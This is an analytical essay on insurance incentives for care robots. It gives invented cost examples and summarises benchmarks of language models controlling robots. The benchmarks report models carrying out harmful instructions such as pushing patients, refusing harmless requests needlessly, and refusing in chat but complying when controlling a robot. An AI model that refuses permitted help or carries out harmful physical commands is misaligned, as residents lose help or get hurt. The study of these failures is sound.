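Anaesthesia is the best-known case of a profession that used insurance claims to make care safer without offering less of it. In the early 1980s American anaesthetists faced high premiums and many claims for death and brain damage. Often the patient had stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody had noticed in time. A pulse oximeter could help by measuring oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger, and a capnograph could help by measuring carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether a breathing tube is in the windpipe or the gullet.

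Harvard's teaching hospitals studied accidents in their insurer's files and adopted standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia in 1985. The American Society of Anesthesiologists approved national standards the next year. It had also begun the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed claims to look for the causes of injuries. In 1989, reviewers of 1,175 of these files judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. By the mid-2000s, the average anaesthetist's premium had fallen by roughly 40% after inflation.

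It is harder to prove that the monitors saved lives. John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, counted 11 major accidents in about a million operations on fairly healthy patients. Ten happened in the 757,000 operations before the standards and one in the 244,000 after them. If the standards had made no difference, a split at least that favourable would still occur about one time in five. A Danish trial of 20,802 patients found that pulse oximeters revealed many more episodes of low oxygen but did not reduce deaths or overall complications, though the trial was far too small to detect a change in very rare deaths. Cheney and colleagues (2006) found that the share of closed claims involving death or brain damage fell steadily from 1975 to 2000, and that the spread of the two monitors did not seem to explain the decline.

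Insurers' share of the credit is also disputed. The law professors David Hyman and Charles Silver argue that lawsuits and premiums pushed anaesthetists to act. Insurers supplied the files, and some offered discounts to doctors who used the new monitors. But anaesthetists did the analysis, and some of the work began without insurers. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer in Boston, was collecting accounts of errors and near misses in the 1970s. The national standards also came before the Closed Claims Project published its main results. A reasonable reading is that insurers provided financial pressure and rare data, and that anaesthetists, who were already worried about accidents, knew how to use both.

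Yale-New Haven Hospital and its insurer introduced team training, standard procedures and a safety nurse on the maternity ward. Liability cases fell from 30 in the five years before the programme to 14 in the five years after. This before-and-after comparison doesn't prove that the programme caused the fall, but the hospital kept delivering babies, so it did not reduce cases by turning patients away.

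### Which findings should apply to robots

A robot does not fear lawsuits, so the reaction that Fang and colleagues found would have to come from people at the company that makes it. A frightened surgeon turns away patients for a few weeks and then recovers, but a manager with the same fear might switch off a skill in every robot, and it would stay off until somebody turned it on again. In the earlier invented comparison, a robot that helped people to stand prevented 30 injuries from falls a year among 1,000 residents. Ten weeks of refusal would allow about six injuries, and three years would allow 90.

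The 5% and 9% figures should not carry over to robots. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan may earn money from it and still treats the patient. A maker paid by monthly subscription earns the same whether its robot helps or declines, at least until customers start to leave. Robots could therefore become more cautious than doctors have, though no one has measured this.

The nursing-home findings should apply more directly, because they concern organisations. Claims would probably be just as poor a guide to which care homes use robots well and which use them badly. Restraint use fell after the law limited restraint itself, and a regulator could similarly limit blanket refusals. Munby's reasoning also suits robots, although he had to weigh the risk of injuring the carer's back. A robot that can safely take the weight removes much of that risk, leaving mainly the resident's own risks and benefits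 to compare.

Anaesthesia is the most hopeful precedent, but anaesthetists had to make their work safer to cut claims, because surgery depended on them and they could not refuse to put people to sleep. The maker of a robot sold mainly to help people stand is in a similar position, whereas a maker whose robot also folds laundry can remove the standing assistance and still have a product to sell.

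## Testing a policy for over-caution and correcting it

An underwriter can check whether a policy would make a robot refuse too much by comparing, for each task, the cost of the injuries people suffer with the part of that cost the policyholder bears. The comparison needs only five numbers and works for any policy.

### The test

Let pₐ be the chance that someone is injured if the robot acts, and pₒ the chance if it declines. L is the cost of an injury, assumed to be the same in both cases. Only part of that cost comes back to the insured company or household as a claim. Call this share λₐ when the robot acted and λₒ when it declined. If injuries are all that matters, the robot should act when

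pₐL < pₒL

but acting lowers the premium, over time, only when

λₐpₐL < λₒpₒL

The two rules agree if λₐ and λₒ are equal. If λₒ is a quarter of λₐ, acting lowers the premium only when it is more than four times as safe as declining. The policy then encourages over-caution on any task where acting is safer than declining, but less than four times as safe.

People also want help for reasons other than safety. Let b be what the help is worth to the user apart from any injury it prevents, and let r be what the maker earns by providing it. The robot should act when pₐL < pₒL + b, but the maker gains from acting when λₐpₐL < λₒpₒL + r.

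### The price of helping someone to stand

In this invented example, a robot in a care home gets ten requests a day for help with standing. If it declines, the resident gets up alone 40% of the time, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury. The chance that a refusal leads to injury, pₒ, is therefore 4 in 100,000. An injury costs $40,000. Most injuries the robot causes lead to claims against its maker, but few families connect a fall with an earlier refusal.

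| For each request | Robot helps | Robot declines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of injury | 1 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Share that returns as a claim | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Expected claims cost | $0.32 | $0.08 |

Over a year of 3,650 requests, helping prevents $4,380 of harm but adds $876 to the maker's claims cost. Helping would cost less to insure than not helping only if the maker cut the risk to below 1 in 400,000, a quarter of its present level, whereas switching the skill off saves the $876 immediately.

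Subscription revenue may not remove the maker's incentive to have the robot refuse to help. If the care home pays $499 a month, the subscription price of NEO, the maker earns $5,988 a year whether the robot helps or not. The maker would profit from the refusals unless they led at least 15% of its customers to cancel. A charge of 25 cents for each assist would just cover the extra claims that result from helping.

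The least certain number is the 40% of residents who get up alone after a refusal. If only 10% did, helping and declining would cause equal harm. If the robot called a carer who usually came in time, and only 5% got up alone, declining would cause $0.20 of harm, compared with $0.40 for helping. Helping could still be right if getting to the bathroom without waiting was worth $0.50 to the resident and she accepted the risk. The underwriter therefore has to compare helping with the robot's best alternative, and needs data on what residents do after a refusal.

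The size of the shares matters as well as their ratio. Suppose a better sensor halves the injury risk, which prevents 20 cents of harm per assist. With λₐ at 0.8, the maker saves 16 cents of that. If both shares were 0.05, the maker would have the right incentive to offer help, but it would save only one cent per assist from the sensor. Trout separates how much of an activity a company does from how carefully it does it, and concentrates on care because insurers find care harder to assess. With robots, the amount of activity deserves as much attention, since a maker can reduce its claims by offering less help.

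The shares also depend on whose costs the underwriter considers. A care home owes its residents help, so its shares might be 0.5 for helping and 0.1 for declining, which gives nearly equal claims costs of $0.20 and $0.16. An exclusion for lifting reduces the insurer's share of lifting injuries to zero, but a solvent maker still owes the damages, so the test should count what the policyholder itself pays.

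### When the price makes a robot too bold

If few injuries from the robot's actions lead to claims, the same arithmetic can encourage too much risk. Household liability insurance usually excludes injuries to relatives who live with the policyholder, so both shares are close to zero when the policyholder's mother lives with him. Suppose she is injured on the stairs 10 times in 100,000 when the robot steadies her and 4 times when her son takes her arm. Using the robot adds $2.40 of expected harm per trip. If it saves him effort worth $1, he should help her himself, but his premium is the same either way. He surely cares more about his mother than about the premium, but he has no way to learn the robot's injury rate. He could have inferred the risk from a higher price for using the robot on stairs.

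Injuries to old people usually bring low damages, which weakens the price in the same way. In a care home, low damages and workers' compensation can together reward the more dangerous choice. The figures below are again invented, with a cost of $40,000 per injury.

| For each lift | Robot lifts the resident | Two nurses lift her |
|---|---|---|
| Who may get hurt | The resident | A nurse |
| Chance of injury | 5 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
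| Expected harm | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| Share that returns as a claim | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected claims cost | $0.20 | $1.08 |

Each lift by the robot saves the home 88 cents in claims and adds 80 cents of harm. The home's liability insurer could prevent this by writing a graded lifting clause, but it has little reason to do so because it seldom pays for the injuries.

### Measuring unsafe acts and needless refusals

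To run the test on a real robot, an underwriter needs to know how often the robot does things it shouldn't and how often it refuses things it should do. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, measured both. They put 72 language models in charge of a simulated care robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. They gave the models 270 harmful instructions, such as to push a patient out of bed or give one patient another's medicine. They also gave them a harmless version of each instruction, similar in length and structure, which a model that refused everything would fail despite its perfect score on the harmful ones.

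On average, the 72 models responded unethically to 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. The two error rates were unrelated across all the models, so a low rate of harmful acts did not generally come from refusing everything. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the versions that obeyed fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless instructions. The comparison included only seven models from each family, and developers have released newer ones since.

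Nakao and Takemoto also tried a simple precaution that an insurer might require. They added reminders to act responsibly to the instructions of the 17 models with the most violations. The violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, one small medical model went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to refusing 96%, which an insurer that checked only for violations would not have noticed.

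The test is less informative about ordinary care. It counts only outright refusals as over-cautious, so a robot that keeps asking a nurse for unnecessary confirmation can still score well. Its instructions are also clearly good or clearly bad, unlike a request for help from a woman who is a little unsteady. The test does treat some inaction as harmful, such as when an instruction tells the robot to ignore an emergency alarm. Most model families did worse on delays of this kind than on theft or damage to the hospital.

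A model that gives safe answers in text may still act unsafely when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the text requests, but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a physical robot with two arms, models that commanded the position of the grippers refused 18% of 612 trials. One model refused every text request but none of its trials on the physical robot. A robot went ahead with the burner task in 174 trials, and the model did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them.

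An insurer should test the robot itself and not rely on results for the language model inside it. But Sun and colleagues scored only unsafe acts, so a robot that never moved would have passed. Passing such a robot would repeat the mistake of nursing homes that thought restraints kept residents safe because a resident tied to a chair seldom walked into danger.

Other tests of household robots and software agents record more kinds of outcome. *SafeMind* (2025) reports whether a robot completed a long task safely, unsafely or not at all. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests software agents, separates justified refusals from needless ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test with 161 household scenarios in which prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the task. *CAPSafe* (2026) found that strong models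 could accurately detect unsafe actions when told enough about the surroundings, but still had trouble planning long tasks that were both safe and successful. For example, a robot might know that boiling soup is dangerous but not think to put it in a flask with a lid. None of these results shows what happens to a person after the robot refuses, which an underwriter needs for pₒ.

### Putting both errors on one scale

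The two error rates are hard to compare until each kind of error has a penalty. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sets penalties in a decision rule for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 points for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. The penalty for asking is 1 point if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry out the unsafe instruction.

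Suppose an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and the robot puts the probability that it is clear at p. Carrying it out has a lower expected cost than asking when

20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p)

which means p must be above 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing is cheaper than asking when p is below 40%. Between 40% and 95%, the robot asks.

A maker that considered only its claims would set different penalties. With the shares from the standing example, the penalty for an unsafe act falls from 20 points to 16, and the penalty for a needless refusal falls from 4 points to 0.2. The insurance therefore means that refusing always carries a lower penalty than asking, so the robot carries out the instruction only if it is more than 98.8% sure, and otherwise refuses without asking.

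Derner tested the rule on text instructions with three small models, which carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, the rule's average penalty was 0.28 points, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the methods it was compared with. Under a simpler version, which relied only on asking the model the same thing ten times and counting its answers, two of the six model set-ups never carried out a clear instruction. Derner also cites earlier findings that telling a language model the penalties for its errors does not reliably lead it to the best decisions, so a maker can't calibrate a robot just by adding the insurer's prices to its instructions.

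An underwriter could apply the same idea in dollars. Suppose a laboratory tests two robots on 1,000 requests for help, 900 of which are safer to accept and 100 safer to decline. A needless refusal adds $1.20 of expected harm, as in the standing example, and an unwise attempt adds $10.

| | Unwise attempts | Needless refusals | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious robot | 10 | 270 | $424 |
| More willing robot | 20 | 45 | $254 |

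The willing robot makes twice as many unwise attempts as the cautious one but causes 40% less harm. An insurer that counted only unwise attempts would give the discount to the maker of the robot that causes more harm.

### How corrections would change the price

Several changes to insurance or the law could bring the shares closer together. The table applies four of them to the standing example, and its shares are guesses about how each might work.

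| Arrangement | λₐ | λₒ | Claims cost of helping | Claims cost of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability cover | 0.8 | 0.05 | $0.32 | $0.08 |
| Added cover for omissions | 0.8 | 0.4 | $0.32 | $0.64 |
| First-party cover for residents | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0.36 | $1.44 |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.05 | 0.05 | $0.02 | $0.08 |
| Insurer that also runs the care home | 0.91 | 0.16 | $0.36 | $0.26 |

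The first three corrections make helping cheaper than declining. In the last row, declining is still cheaper, even though "claims cost" includes the care home's own losses.

### Paying for falls after a refusal

An insurer could pay a fixed $16,000 whenever a resident is injured in a fall within an hour of a refusal. This would raise λₒ to about 0.4, twice the 0.2 needed to make helping and declining cost the same. Neither ordinary liability policies nor existing robot policies promise such a payment. According to 이, the robot policy that Tokio Marine & Nichido planned to start selling in November 2026 covers compensation when a malfunction harms someone. A robot that declines as its engineers intended has not malfunctioned.

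The insurer would find it hard to tell which falls a refusal caused. A resident who asks for help six times a day and is refused each time could spend six hours in the hour after a refusal, and some of her falls in those hours would have happened anyway. The insurer could cover only falls that happen while the resident is getting up, if the robot's event recorder was running.

A more serious problem is that cover for omissions could discourage makers from offering a skill at all, since they could avoid the charge by leaving it out. A Japanese humanoid called Ena, which the start-up Enactic plans to sell from 2028, will clean rooms, do laundry and watch over residents at night. Suzuki and Hirata (2026) report in *介護現場の人手不足を補う「ヒト型助手ロボット」* that such tasks make up about 30% of care work, and that staff will still bathe, toilet and move residents. That may be a sensible division of labour, particularly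 if it lets carers answer calls sooner. But an insurer that charged for refusals to help residents stand would charge Enactic nothing, because Ena leaves that work to staff. The same insurer would charge a maker whose robot helped nine residents in ten and refused the tenth.

### Cover for the resident, whoever was at fault

First-party cover avoids that problem if the resident is the one insured. The care home would buy a policy that pays for any injury from a fall or from a robot, regardless of who caused it. The policy would pay for the same falls in a home with no robot, so the care home would save money by getting a robot that prevented them. In the example, a year of requests would cost $1,314 to insure if the robot always helped and $5,256 if it always declined.

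Trout concludes that insurers are best able to reduce harm under no-fault or exclusive liability, where the law makes one party pay without proof of carelessness. He writes about catastrophes caused by advanced AI, but the reasoning also applies to falls. When nobody has to prove fault, the insurer has less to gain from advice on winning lawsuits and more from preventing injuries.

The resident's right to sue complicates this arrangement. If she keeps it, the robot's maker still faces the original shares of 0.8 and 0.05, and may switch the skill off even if the home's insurer wants it on. If she gives it up, as American workers do in exchange for workers' compensation, she could receive a modest fixed benefit for an injury that a jury would have valued much higher. A compromise would be to pay the fixed benefit at once and let her sue only for the rest. The home's insurer could also recover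 part of its costs from the maker when a bad grip caused the injury, but not when the decision to help did.

These payments would make insurance look more expensive than it is now. Most of the added cost comes from existing harm that residents, their families and health insurers already pay for. The policy would move that cost to a business that can act to reduce falls.

### Completed tasks and human carers

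Comparing makers by claims per completed task avoids rewarding an idle fleet, but charging them for each completed task would reward one. In the standing example, the maker would pay 32 cents when the robot helped and nothing when it refused. An insurer could instead charge the same amount for every request, whether the robot helped or refused, so the maker would save nothing during the year from refusals. The insurer could then use claims per completed task to set the next year's rate.

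Makers could still improve their records by refusing the frailest residents, and a small fleet wouldn't provide enough data to adjust for frailty. Residents might also stop asking a robot that usually declines, and fewer requests would reduce the maker's bill.

Comparing the robot with human carers would be fairer than expecting zero injuries. If carers and unanswered calls together led to 4 injuries in 100,000 requests and the robot's help led to 1, the robot would deserve a good rating despite its claims. The maker's insurer would still have to collect 32 cents for each assist to pay those claims, because the three injuries the robot prevented would mostly have cost somebody else. Only an insurer that also covered the care home could offer a large discount based on the comparison. Other insurers would mainly use it as evidence in court or in a rate filing.

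The human standard also changes as carers get better equipment. Suzuki and Hirata describe a Japanese system that detects when a resident sits up or leaves the bed and lets staff check by video. A facility that installed it reportedly halved its room visits and had 20% fewer falls. A maker's robot should have to outperform carers who have such equipment.

### A safe harbour for tested behaviour

Legislators could protect a maker from liability for robot actions that an independent laboratory had tested and approved in the current software. If this reduced λₐ to 0.05, helping would cost the maker less than declining. This protection might also reassure managers who fear a single large verdict.

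This safe harbour would deprive the injured resident of most of her compensation. The maker would also have little reason to improve an approved grip, since halving the injuries would save it one cent per assist. A stronger safe harbour could make an over-cautious robot reckless. If it reduced λₐ to 0.01, helping would be cheaper than declining until helping was five times as dangerous.

A narrower law could protect the maker from liability for the robot's decision to help, but not for the way the robot carried it out. A resident with a broken arm couldn't argue that the robot should have refused, but she could argue that it should have held her by a belt around the waist. Each update that changed how the robot handles people would suspend the protection until the laboratory had tested the robot again. American courts that weigh risks against benefits might protect the decision to help without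 a new law, although the maker would have to pay for a trial first. European countries have much less freedom to pass such a law, because the Product Liability Directive allows few departures from its rules.

### An insurer that runs care homes

A company that insured a care home and also ran it would bear more of the cost of both errors. Sompo Holdings, a large Japanese insurance group, is the closest example. The group has separate divisions for property and casualty insurance, life insurance, and nursing care, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sompo Holdings*. *「人間」と「テクノロジー」の共生による新しい介護のあり方* (Kataoka, 2020) reports that the group's subsidiary Sompo Care had 23,387 employees and ran 281 care homes and similar facilities in spring 2020.

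If an injury sends a resident to hospital for 30 days and the home loses $150 a day, the group loses $4,500, or about 11% of the injury's $40,000 cost, whether the robot caused the fall or failed to prevent it. Adding this 11% to both shares gives the last row of the table. The gap between helping and declining shrinks from 24 cents to about 10, but the group still saves money when the robot declines. The resident, the hospital and public insurance bear most of the cost of a fall, even when one group owns both the insurer and the home.

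Wages matter more than claims here. If a carer comes after 60% of refusals and spends five minutes on each, at $20 an hour, each assist by the robot saves an average of $1 in staff time. The group would then want the robot to help as long as its injury risk stayed below about 3.5 in 100,000. That is close to the 4 in 100,000 at which helping and declining cause equal harm, though different wages or hospital stays could easily have moved it further away. Any care home that pays its own staff has this incentive, whoever insures it. Sompo also cites staff shortages as the reason for its interest in AI. Its chief executive, Mikio Okumura, said in an interview reported by NBC Los Angeles that technology could take over some of the tasks people do while improving care.

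Sompo can see falls that never become claims, which other insurers cannot. Sompo Care's laboratory, Future Care Lab in Japan, is one of eight core sites that the Japanese health ministry, 厚生労働省, has chosen to evaluate care technology and measure its effects. Coverager's *Palantir expands SOMPO partnership* reports that Sompo has used the same data platform to support its care facilities since 2020 and, more recently, to handle insurance claims and make underwriting recommendations. The group could in principle match a robot's refusals with later falls and give its underwriters a measured value for pₒ, but there is no public sign that it does. The care and insurance businesses may not share residents' records even though they use the same platform, and privacy rules may prevent them from doing so.

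In November 2026 Sompo signed an agreement with the telecommunications company NTT on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as robots. Telecompaper's *NTT partners Sompo Holdings to develop physical AI for care sector* describes plans to identify uses in care and fit the technology into daily operations, from research and trials through to commercial sale. The aims it lists do not include pricing insurance. Trials in Sompo's own care homes could still produce the comparison between robots and human carers that underwriters need, provided staff recorded what happened after a robot refused a task as carefully as they recorded injuries from contact with one.

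If the partners go on to sell robots, Sompo might sell a robot, run the home where it works and insure both. If a resident fell and broke her hip there, a Sompo adjuster would decide whether Sompo's own robot was to blame. The group could save money by preventing the next fall, but also by recording this one as an ordinary accident. Misrecording would be harder if an outside investigator had access to the robot's log, or if each home had to publish the number of falls that followed a robot's refusal to help alongside the number of injuries caused by contact with a robot.
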